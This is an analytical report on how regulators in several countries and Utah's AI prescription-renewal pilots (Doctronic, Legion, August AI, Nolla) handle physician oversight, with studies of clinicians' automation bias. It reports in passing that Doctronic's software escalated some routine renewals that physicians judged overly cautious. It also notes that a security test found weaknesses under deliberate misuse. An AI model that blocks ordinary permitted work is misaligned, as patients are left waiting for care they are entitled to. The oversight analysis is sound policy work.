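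The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, is more concrete. It revised its guidance for online pharmacies in February 2025, after concern that people were obtaining weight-loss injections by giving false answers on forms. For several groups of drugs, the prescriber should independently verify what the patient reports rather than rely on a questionnaire alone. These include antibiotics, drugs that people may misuse, weight-loss medicines and drugs that need continuing monitoring. For a weight-loss drug, the prescriber has to confirm the patient's weight, height or body mass index. They could do this through a video call, an in-person appointment, the patient's clinical records or contact with the patient's general practitioner (GP).

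Lithium and warfarin are typical of the drugs that need monitoring. Lisinopril needs some too, though less, so it arguably belongs in the same category. If it does, a British prescriber handling Glenn's request would have to look beyond his answers, and his GP's records would probably contain the blood tests that his pharmacy record lacks.

The guidance also bars a pharmacy's website from letting patients choose a prescription drug and its quantity before they consult a prescriber. This is meant to stop people from choosing a drug and then filling in a form to justify it. A pre-filled prescription creates a similar risk, because the clinician may look for reasons to confirm a choice already on the screen.

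Because the GPhC regulates pharmacies as well as pharmacists, it can take action against the business that sets the pace of approvals. Its general standards require pharmacies to have enough qualified staff to provide services safely, and prohibit targets or incentives that compromise patients' safety or professional judgement. An inspector could therefore challenge a quota of 60 approvals an hour without first finding a patient it had harmed. The standards do not specify a maximum approval rate.

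### Australia's real-time consultation

Since September 2023, the Medical Board of Australia's telehealth guidelines have treated prescribing without a real-time consultation as poor practice that the board does not support. The consultation can be in person, by video or by telephone. This specifically includes prescribing in response to requests by questionnaire, text, email or online chat when the doctor has never spoken with the patient. A doctor who prescribes in those circumstances must be able to explain why doing so was appropriate and necessary.

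An Australian doctor who had never spoken to Glenn would therefore be expected to call him, however thorough the AI interview was. The doctor could then hear about the ibuprofen or the recent dose change from Glenn instead of depending on the software's summary, and the call would set some minimum on the time spent on each case. But a two-minute call in which the doctor reads out the software's conclusions and Glenn agrees would also count as a real-time consultation. The rule also makes the service less convenient for patients, and a phone call cannot provide a potassium result.

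On AI in general, Australian regulators expect practitioners to apply human judgement to its output and to remain responsible for the care they provide. These duties still apply when the medical-device regulator has approved the product.

### India and China: no prescriptions by software

India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines, issued in March 2020, expressly forbid AI platforms to counsel patients or prescribe. AI may help a registered doctor evaluate, diagnose or manage a patient, but the doctor must communicate with the patient directly and deliver the final prescription. A doctor who approves Glenn's pre-filled renewal without communicating with the patient would not meet the guidelines, even after reading the whole transcript.

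India's telemedicine guidelines recognise text messages and email as well as live consultations. They sort drugs into lists according to whether a doctor may prescribe them after any type of consultation, only after a video consultation, or only in follow-up care. Doctors may not prescribe controlled drugs remotely, and prescribing without at least a provisional diagnosis is professional misconduct. In August 2023, the country's medical regulator issued new conduct rules with revised telemedicine provisions, but it suspended them the same month and restored the earlier regulations.

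China restricts who can get a prescription online. Under rules from 2018, an internet hospital, which is an online service tied to a physical institution, may treat only returning patients with certain common or chronic diseases. The doctor must obtain medical records showing that a physical institution has already made the diagnosis, and must stop and refer the patient if the condition now calls for an in-person examination. A pharmacist must approve the prescription before it takes effect.

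Supervision rules issued in 2022 require the treating doctor to write the prescription personally and prohibit the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Software may not impersonate or replace the doctor. It is not entirely clear whether a doctor may approve a pre-filled prescription. A strict reading would prohibit this because the prescription is still automatically generated, while a looser reading would prohibit only prescriptions that no doctor has considered. Under the looser reading, an inspector who sees only the signature could not tell whether the doctor had considered the prescription.

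The Chinese rules also forbid tying staff pay to drug sales, which removes one reason to approve quickly. Hospitals must keep the text, audio and video of online consultations for at least three years and give provincial regulators access to their data. Such records would show what Glenn told the service and what the doctor wrote back, but not whether the doctor read his answers before replying.

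### The EU's AI Act and automation bias

In the European Union, national law determines who may prescribe and whether a doctor must speak to the patient first. EU law defines prescriptions as issued by a qualified professional, which excludes software acting alone. The AI Act adds requirements for the software and for the organisations that use it.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The system must also enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, an unusual step in a statute. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

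Prescribing software would usually count as high-risk because of medical-device law. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an assessment by an outside body before sale, and an AI device that needs one is high-risk under the Act. A program that interviewed Glenn and recommended renewal would almost certainly be high-risk, though one that merely copied his old prescription onto a new form might not be.

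These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the original Act they were to start on August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2, 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 14 would not apply to them directly.

Even in force, Article 14 would leave much open to interpretation. People can be aware of automation bias and still not resist it, yet a developer could argue that a training module and an on-screen warning are enough. The article requires oversight to suit the risks and context of use, which might include the pace of work, but it does not mention time. EU lawmakers were more exact about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it,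 but no comparable rule applies to prescriptions.

### Recognising an adequate review

Suppose two clinicians each receive Glenn's case, and the screen shows acceptable kidney results. One reads the transcript, compares it with the software's note and approves the renewal after four minutes. The other approves it in ten seconds. Both prescriptions are correct, and both charts contain the same rationale because the software wrote it.

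Most of these standards would not distinguish between the two clinicians. Both took responsibility, could have overridden the software, and could probably give FSMB a plausible rationale if asked later, since the note contains one. India's rule would also require a message to the patient, and Australia's would require a conversation. Either could reveal that the second clinician did not know the case, but only if Glenn said something that did not fit the note.

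The British rule on independent verification is better because an inspector can check whether someone consulted the GP's record. China's requirement for an earlier diagnosis can be checked in the same way. Some professional standards do specify what information the clinician must obtain, so the common criticism that they assign responsibility without describing adequate review is only partly right. These standards do much less to establish whether the clinician then considered that information.

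Eleven US organisations warned FSMB that pressure to approve quickly could turn supervision into rubber-stamping, in a letter published by the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen (2026). They asked for oversight that is "substantive, not symbolic". They want boards to require clinicians to document when they intervene and when they override or reject AI output. They also want records of what information the system relied on, what it recommended and how the clinician responded.

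Those records would make investigations easier, and an investigator would at least have reason to question a clinician who had never rejected anything in 5,000 cases. But if the software is usually right, a careful clinician will also approve nearly everything. For Glenn's renewal, the proposed records would show two approvals. To tell them apart, an investigator would also need to know what each clinician opened and for how long, and the letter does not include a request for that information.

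### Why regulators prefer a flexible standard

FSMB leaves the standard loose because it expects rules for specific uses of AI to be ineffective, as regulation cannot keep pace with the technology. It recommends relying on established ethical principles, which apply whatever tool a doctor uses. Utah's questionnaire ban lends this some support, because it is unclear whether the ban covers AI interviews, while a duty to identify contraindications would clearly apply to them.

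FSMB also warns boards against overreach. Boards have authority over doctors but not over software or the companies that make it, so a detailed rule about screens or queues could exceed their powers. A flexible standard allows scrutiny to rise with risk. In FSMB's model, scrutiny rises as a tool's functions come closer to the practice of medicine. A program that drafts prescriptions would get more scrutiny than one that schedules appointments, without a separate rule for each.

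These are good reasons not to prescribe a method of review, but weaker reasons not to require evidence of review. India's ban on prescribing by AI predates today's language models and still applies to them, because it concerns who must act, not how the software works. A rule requiring services to record what the clinician opened before approving could last just as long. FSMB itself recommends that developers design AI tools so that boards can audit them and judge whether a doctor who relied on one fell below the standard of care. A flexible standard depends on that kind of record. Without it, a board investigating Glenn's renewal may have little more than a signature and a note written by the software under review.

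### The rules compared

| Standard | May software issue a prescription? | Is live contact necessary? | What must the clinician verify? | Time or workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, FSMB | No direct ban; a doctor must apply judgement to any AI output | No, if care meets the usual standard | History, contraindications and a rationale for following the AI | No rule |
| US, AMA policy | Only at the treating physician's direction, under the 2026 position | Not under its AI policy | The AI's output, through a "final review" | No limit; AI should not add to clinicians' burden |
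| UK | No | Not always | That a repeat drug is still needed, effective and tolerated; for some drugs, the patient's answers, from another source | No number; pharmacies need enough staff, and targets must not compromise judgement |
| Australia | No | Yes, in general, if the doctor has never spoken with the patient | The patient's condition, and any AI output | No number |
| India | No, by express ban | Depends on the drug and the type of visit; direct communication always | At least a provisional diagnosis, and that the drug is on a permitted list | No number |
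| China | No, by express ban | No, but only returning patients qualify | An earlier diagnosis, from medical records | No number; pay may not depend on drug sales |
| EU | No | National law decides | No set list; Article 14 requires that overseers can interpret and override the AI, from August 2027 at the earliest | No number; overseers need training, authority and support |

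## Utah's pilots: reducing physician review in stages

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company, for a limited time, to find out whether the rule still serves its purpose. The agency that enforces the rule must consent, which for prescribing is the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, prescription renewals were the first clinical use because the task is narrow and the safety question is easy to state. Doctronic got the first agreement. Legion Health, August AI and Nolla Health have since received approval for software that renews or starts prescriptions, each with its own review stages.

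### What Doctronic agreed to

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the Division and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement on October 23 and 24, 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the partnership on January 6, 2026, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. The service opened that month, more than two months into the term.

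Glenn's renewal followed the patient path in this agreement. The agreement also requires Doctronic to tell him, before the interview, that he is dealing with AI, how it will use his data and how to complain to the state. He must acknowledge this and consent to taking part. He pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). After a limited number of renewals, which the agreement doesn't specify, he has to see a Utah-licensed clinician, in person or by telehealth. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that the whole process almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

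Doctronic also promised to log every decision the software makes and to have a language model grade every conversation for quality and safety. The grader might catch an interview that skipped Glenn's allergies, but it would not catch a kidney result that never came up, because it grades only the conversation.

The list of permitted drugs, or formulary, had 192 entries at signing. Most are drugs that people take for years, such as lisinopril, metformin for diabetes and sertraline for depression. The list also includes melatonin, vitamin E and ibuprofen. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, and a headache remedy that contains butalbital, a barbiturate. That left 190 entries, which helps to explain why published counts range from 190 to 192. The state kept several drugs that prevent blood clots. Alan Smith, who chairs the medical licensing board, objected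 to these in The Philadelphia Inquirer because a patient may have developed a stomach ulcer or another cause of internal bleeding since the last prescription.

A physician can become involved if Glenn asks for one or the software detects a conflict or danger. The pharmacist can also refer the renewal to a physician at Doctronic, and the software must escalate a case that is too complex. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but does not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell how many other illnesses or drugs would make a case too complex.

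### The three phases, and what the 250 counts

Under the agreement, physicians review prescriptions beforehand in the first phase, afterward in the second, and only by sample in the third. The first phase covers 250 cases, but accounts differ on how these are counted. Fortune reported in January that the 250 applied to each category of medication, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, describes them as the first 250 patients.

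The commentary was right about the signed text, but the state later changed the rule. Each group of medicines now advances separately once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group, though the office must still approve each move. The FAQ covers only the step from phase one to phase two, so the 1,000 patients in phase two may still be counted across all groups.

This rule is much more cautious. Under the original rule, Doctronic could have begun renewing blood thinners without prior review after 250 patients, even if most of them had wanted allergy tablets. The FAQ does not define a group, but the formulary sorts its drugs into nine classes, including cardiovascular drugs, eye drugs and blood thinners. If those are the groups, physicians would have to review 2,250 renewals in advance before all nine classes could move to the next stage.

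Sources also disagree about phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10 per cent sample in that phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal. State officials told the medical board the same in April. Sampling starts in phase three, when Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

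The agreement lists measures of success for each phase, including how often physicians and the software agree, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and patient satisfaction, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. According to the FAQ, a tool "ordinarily" has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it advances, but Doctronic's signed agreement lets the office decide what rate is high enough.

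### The telehealth duties the state set aside

Software that authorised renewals without a licence would normally break Utah law, but the Division promised not to enforce this against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The telehealth statute's other duties apply to the software as if it were a provider, with the following exceptions.

| Duty of a telehealth provider | How the agreement treats the software |
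|---|---|
| Establish a relationship with a new patient | Compliant if it follows the agreed patient path |
| Take a history, establish a diagnosis and identify contraindications before prescribing | Compliant if it follows the agreed patient path |
| Not prescribe solely from a questionnaire or patient-generated history | Compliant if it follows the agreed patient path |
| Refer patients elsewhere when they need it | Compliant if it follows the escalation rules |
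| Keep a medical record and make it available to the patient | Exempt |
| Hold a licence in good standing | Exempt |

The second row makes the most difference to patients. A clinician who renews Glenn's lisinopril has to identify the contraindications. The software only has to complete the interview and record checks that Utah officials approved in advance, and the state will treat the duty as met even if those checks miss his failing kidneys.

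The record exemption is odd because Doctronic has promised to log every decision. The company should therefore have a detailed account of how it handled Glenn's case, but the telehealth statute would not require the software to give him access to it. The duty to send his regular doctor a report within two weeks appears to remain, because the exceptions do not cover it. The agreement also does not waive the requirement to meet the same standards of practice as in-person care.

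### The physician who supplies only a name

Each prescription still carries a physician's name. The Division promised not to discipline a clinician who relies on the software "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or another health professional. The promise extends to unprofessional conduct. In phase three, a physician could therefore be the named prescriber on thousands of renewals without opening one, and the Division would not discipline them for it.

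The protection seems to shrink as the physician does more. A physician who reads Glenn's transcript in phase one and overlooks the ibuprofen has done more than supply a name, so the Division could presumably discipline that physician but not a colleague who read nothing. Doctronic might struggle to find named prescribers for phase three without this kind of promise, but it leaves the professional risk with the physicians who check.

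In its FAQ, the office tells the public that licensed professionals are responsible for what the tool does and that their licensing standards are "untouched". Both statements are hard to reconcile with the signed promise.

The promise binds only the Division, so an injured patient can still sue. The state also requires malpractice insurance that covers AI, or self-insurance. But in May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Under those terms, a patient who had paid $4 for one renewal could recover at most $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the medical board, lists updated terms among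 the changes to the pilot. According to Nonalgorithmic, a critique in JAMA Internal Medicine at the end of August still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration.

### Doctronic's evidence before launch

Doctronic supported its application with *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, an urgent care study co-written by Pavelle and his co-founder Adam Oskowitz. The study compared the company's AI with board-certified clinicians on 500 telehealth encounters. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent, and the study found no invented clinical information. Experts reviewed cases where the diagnoses differed and judged that the AI did better in 36.1 per cent of them.

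The match rates for diagnosis and treatment are surprisingly far apart. The AI and the clinician disagreed about the most likely diagnosis in about 95 of the 500 cases, but about treatment in only four. So in at least 91 cases the plans matched despite different diagnoses. Many of these patients may have needed the same simple care whatever they had, or the authors may have counted fairly loose similarities as a match.

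Urgent care visits are a poor test of how the software would handle renewals. A patient with a new cough can describe most of what the clinician needs to know, but Glenn feels well, and the information that matters may be a blood test result from last spring. The study supports the claim that the software can hold a competent medical conversation, but does little to show that it can detect when a long-term drug is no longer safe.

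### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months of phase one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the rest. The first physician to review a recommended renewal approved it 91 per cent of the time. In 97 per cent of these cases, either the first or a second physician found renewal appropriate. Fierce Healthcare notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

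Applied to 100 typical cases, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Software's decision | Physicians' judgement | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician approved | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | First physician wanted more information; second approved | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither approved | 2 |
| Escalated | Physician agreed with the escalation | 19 |
| Escalated | Physician judged it overly cautious | 9 |

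Doctronic has publicly described this result as 97 per cent agreement with human doctors. The first physician's 91 per cent agreement is closer to what most people would understand by that. The second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. State officials told the medical board that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That would be a fair defence of the 9 per cent disagreement, although the physicians making the comparison worked for the company.

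When the two physicians disagreed about a renewal, it was often about whether the AI had gathered enough information. First physicians who did not approve wanted more, such as laboratory results to confirm that renewal was safe. The second physician usually thought renewal was appropriate on the information the AI had gathered, but that approval did not provide the test results the first physician wanted.

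The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic had rated the disputed cases as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office judged them unlikely to harm typical users. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock access, support in several languages and more thorough patient histories.

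Officials welcomed the excess caution and said they were in no rush to reduce it. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would spare some patients an unnecessary wait, but the five-month figures come from the cautious version. If Doctronic loosened the escalation rules, physicians would have to measure agreement again on the cases the software used to pass to them. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers, warned in JAMA Health Forum about a related problem, "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

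### January to September

More recent figures come from reports that Doctronic filed with the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and public radio station KUER published it on October 22. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of that story, there were 2,317 renewal requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety concerns in 13 of the reviewed renewals.

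Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is about a quarter, while the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases in the first five months. The two figures probably count different things. A "request" may include people who gave up, failed the identity check or wanted a drug that was not on the list. The AI may also have escalated far more cases over the summer. The published totals are not detailed enough to explain the difference, but the AI handled a small volume, well short of the tens of thousands of patients that Doctronic's founders told Fortune it could serve in Utah in its first year.

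The 13 renewals are the best available indication of how useful prior review is. If all of them arose in phase one, a physician could have stopped each one before it reached a pharmacy. Had they arisen in phase two, the patient could already have had the drug when the physician objected. In phase three, with 5 to 10 per cent of cases sampled, a physician would on average have reviewed about one of them. The published figures don't show how much harm the 13 would have done, and a physician can raise a safety concern about a renewal that would have caused no harm.

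The company also reports no adverse events. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a patient who bleeds while taking a blood thinner may tell a hospital but not Doctronic. The office says in its FAQ that it verifies key figures. According to Nonalgorithmic, that review had only recently begun when the KUER story appeared, and the state was relying on 10 volunteer clinicians, not an official auditor.

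### The medical board's call for suspension

On April 20, eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. Its members argued that medical professionals must review such proposals beforehand, and that patients who keep renewing a drug without reassessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

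The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026), the heads of the Division and the AI office said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They denied any financial interest in the result and told the board that it should have discussed its letter in a public meeting. They mainly argued that a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal, so the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

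The officials' reply was a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since in phase one a physician still reviews prescriptions before they reach the pharmacy. It answered the board's underlying objection less well, because the pilot is meant to test whether that review can be reduced, and the officials plan to remove the protection they cited. They also treat a physician's approval as proof of reassessment, even if the physician had no more information than the software.

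The two sides have since set up a working group, and the office now presents new proposals to the group before approving them. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) and its Utah chapter urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer that Doctronic had so far been too cautious, often sending uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

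### Ordinary renewals and missing blood tests

In its memorandum of May 6, the office considered the narrower question of whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's full health record. It argued mainly that many ordinary renewals happen without one, citing telehealth services and emergency refills by pharmacists as well as the clinic queues described earlier. A strict requirement would hold Doctronic to a higher standard than those renewals. It would also exclude some of the people the pilot might help, since about 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

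The office also considers the harm from going without medicine, citing an estimate of 125,000 US deaths a year associated with people not taking their drugs as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30 per cent of that problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. If that is right, even perfect online renewals would leave most of the problem unsolved, but the benefit could still be large.

The office concedes in the same memorandum that its comparisons are imperfect. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know the patient's history, but an AI interview has neither advantage.

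The office considered three options. It could require Doctronic to retrieve the full record or arrange a free telehealth appointment, have Doctronic recommend these steps but let patients decline, or leave the pilot unchanged. It chose the second, so Glenn could decline both steps and still get his lisinopril. Doctronic would make the recommendation on the first or second visit and record the reason if the patient refused.

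Two of the reasons for choosing the softer option are shaky. One is that physicians review every renewal in phase one, which will stop being true. The other is the claim, already doubtful for lisinopril, that the formulary excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Later in the same document, the office proposes safeguards for drugs on the list that plainly do need it:

- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots, the software would screen for bleeding before each renewal, and the first renewal would last only 30 days. Patients would see a physician at about 90 days and need current laboratory results on file.
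- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic used for high blood pressure, the patient would need a basic blood panel within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at 90 days.
- For steroids such as prednisone, the software could not renew short courses on its own, and long-term users would see a physician at 60 days and then every quarter.

These rules are sensible, and for the drugs they cover, they would largely answer the board. But they don't cover lisinopril, which Glenn takes, so the proposal would not require him to have a blood test on file for it, as it would for chlorthalidone.

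Jaiswal and colleagues, from institutions including MIT, McGill and Stanford, made this point in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, a critique published in JAMA Internal Medicine on August 31. They found nothing in the public materials to show that the system could see laboratory results or physicians' notes. They concluded, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

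TechTarget reports that the software escalates some cases because the patient needs new laboratory work, which addresses at least part of the problem. But for the results themselves, the software may still depend on what Glenn knows.

### Whether the pilot has continued

The original term ended on October 24, 2026. The signed agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the state's FAQ says that the office may grant two but does not announce any. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available on November 19. This suggests that the state extended the agreement, because Doctronic would otherwise have lost its protection from enforcement.

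The current phase is also uncertain. Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. The later figures suggest that most drugs have stayed there. The AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September. If those are the renewals that count towards the threshold of 250 for each group of medicines, at most two groups could have reached it. The office would then have had to approve their move to the next phase.

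### Legion, August AI and Nolla

Legion Health's pilot covers the renewal of psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. It excludes antipsychotics, benzodiazepines and all controlled drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the reviews follow the same sequence as in Doctronic's original agreement, but with pass marks. Physicians must agree with the software in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions are sent, and agreement must exceed 99 per cent.

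Doctronic's five-month results would have failed the first of these tests with either the 91 or the 97 per cent figure. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Legion has a narrower set of drugs and the office does not explain how it will treat a second physician's opinion. It still shows how important it is to set the threshold in advance.

Legion's escalation rules are more specific too. The software must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. A reviewer can check whether the software followed these rules, but it is much harder to check whether it followed an unpublished threshold for complexity.

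Utah added three pilots in October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that they could eventually let AI provide care plans and medication without human review. One of the three, Expect Fitness, offers physical therapy and does not prescribe. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state launched the pilots with outside evaluators. Two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

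Like Doctronic and Legion, August AI renews existing prescriptions. The FAQ gives only the rules that all three share. Under those rules, a physician reviews every renewal in advance until the company meets its benchmarks. The software may then send renewals directly to the pharmacist.

Nolla Health's software goes further by diagnosing acne and recommending a first prescription. The state limits it to mild cases and to treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It may not recommend isotretinoin, a much riskier acne drug taken by mouth, or treat anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding. Two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription before it goes out. Nolla can apply to move to weekly retrospective review after hundreds of cases with at least 95 per cent agreement and no missed "hard stops", the rules that force the software to block or escalate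 a case.

| Pilot | Before the prescription goes out | First stage after that | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic: about 190 common drugs | A physician reviews every renewal, for 250 prescriptions in each drug group | A physician reviews every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent |
| Legion: psychiatric drugs | A physician reviews the first 250 requests; agreement must exceed 98 per cent | Physicians review the next 1,000; agreement must exceed 99 per cent | Monthly random sample |
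| August AI: existing prescriptions | A physician reviews every renewal until the company meets its benchmarks | The software may send renewals directly | The FAQ gives no figure |
| Nolla: first prescriptions for acne | Two physicians approve every prescription; agreement must reach 95 per cent, with no missed hard stops | Weekly retrospective review | Monthly audit of at least 10 per cent, plus every adverse event and disagreement |

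Nolla has a lower pass mark than Legion, even though Nolla starts treatments and Legion renews them. The drugs partly explain this, since a poorly chosen acne cream usually does less harm than a poorly managed antidepressant. The rule on hard stops also separates serious errors from ordinary differences of opinion. At 95 per cent agreement, the five disagreements out of 100 cases could be harmless ones about which cream to try first, or they could be prescriptions for pregnant patients. Only the prescriptions for pregnant patients should keep the software under prior review.

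The rules for Nolla also require any severe adverse event or critical system failure to be reported to state regulators within 24 hours, and physicians then resume checking every prescription. Doctronic's signed agreement has no automatic return to full physician review. The office can cancel or renegotiate the agreement at any time, but someone there would first have to notice a problem and decide to act.

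## Why clinicians accept wrong recommendations from software

Utah's pilots are based on the assumption that a physician who checks a renewal beforehand will catch a bad one. Doctronic's agreement figures cannot confirm this, because they don't measure how many bad recommendations the physicians approved. To measure that, researchers have to give clinicians advice they know is wrong and count how many follow it. Several teams have done this with medical students, doctors and pharmacists, but all of them used simulated tasks and none tested the reviewers at a telehealth service.

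### Missing alerts and false alarms

The experiment closest to a prescriber's daily work is nearly ten years old. Lyell and colleagues recruited 120 medical students in Australia, all in the last two years of their degrees, and gave each of them nine simulated patients. For each patient, the student read a short history and then entered a list of drugs, only one of which was dangerous for that patient. Students could consult a standard drug reference on the same system, which contained enough information to identify the problem.

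Each student worked under three conditions:

- **No decision support.** The researchers told the students that the alerts were off and advised them to use the reference.
- **Correct decision support.** The software displayed an alert for the dangerous drug and for nothing else.
- **Incorrect decision support.** The software displayed no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one.

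The students knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong, and the researchers had told them always to double-check.

| Error | No decision support | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug, simple cases | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Prescribed the dangerous drug, complex cases | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| Left out a safe drug, simple cases | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Left out a safe drug, complex cases | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

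A third set of cases was simple but included an interruption. Across all three sets, incorrect software raised omission errors by 24.5 to 33.3 percentage points compared with no software. It raised commission errors, which here meant leaving out safe drugs, by 51.7 to 65.8 points.

The students often missed the dangerous drug on their own, so even unreliable software could have helped them. Across all cases, they missed it 49 per cent of the time without software, 8 per cent with correct software and 78 per cent with incorrect software. If those rates stayed the same however reliable the software was, it would reduce missed errors as long as it flagged more than about 41 per cent of the dangerous drugs. That threshold is low, which is a good reason to keep imperfect alerts. But a human reviewer is there mainly to catch what the software misses, and on those cases the students did much worse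 than they did without software.

The study's design may have exaggerated the omission errors, because whenever the software failed to flag the dangerous drug, it also raised a false alarm about another one. A student who had just dealt with that alert may have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking. In the example where the software does not flag Glenn's ibuprofen, there is no false alarm, so the effect could be smaller.

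Neither interruptions nor complex cases made automation bias worse in the study by Lyell and colleagues, although the researchers had expected both to. Students were interrupted while reading drug information and had to calculate a dose from three facts held in memory. The complex cases had eight drugs to prescribe instead of three, with more conditions and test results to compare. The researchers suggest that half-finished orders on the screen helped students resume their work, and that the complex cases may not have been hard enough to make a difference. Interruptions in a clinic can be much more disruptive, so the study is weak evidence that interruptions are harmless.

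The participants were also inexperienced prescribers. Most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and only seven of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing. The software they used displayed fixed alerts about single drugs, whereas current AI interviews patients and writes fluent arguments for renewing prescriptions.

### Checking less, and checking without noticing

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) uses computer logs from the same experiment to show what the students looked at. Students who opened the drug reference spent 34 per cent of their time on it when working without alerts, 18 per cent with correct alerts and 27 per cent with incorrect ones. Fewer students opened the entry for the dangerous drug when the software had failed to flag it than when they had no software.

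Students who missed the dangerous drug spent 24.7 per cent of their time checking the reference, compared with 28.4 per cent for those who caught it. The difference is real but small, about six seconds in a typical simple case lasting 2 minutes 45 seconds.

Many students looked up the information they needed and still made the wrong decision. When the software was wrong, 46 per cent of those who opened the relevant entry went on to prescribe the dangerous drug, compared with 35 per cent when there was no software. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing", and one explanation is that people who already trust an answer read the evidence less carefully. A separate analysis of the same students fits that explanation, since those who missed errors had experienced a lower mental load than those who caught them and so seem to have been making less effort rather than being overwhelmed.

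The students had no time limit, so automation bias can occur without a deadline, though a deadline may add to it. The finding also limits what an investigator could learn from a log of the pages a reviewer opened. Even if a log proved that Glenn's clinician had the transcript with the new 10 mg dose on screen for a full minute, the clinician could still have approved 20 mg.

### Doctors trained to question AI

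More recent trials have tested qualified doctors using language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their ordinary reference sources and, if they chose, suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

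About 70 per cent of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Across six cases, physicians with unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose suggestions were flawed in three of the cases averaged 73.3 per cent. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

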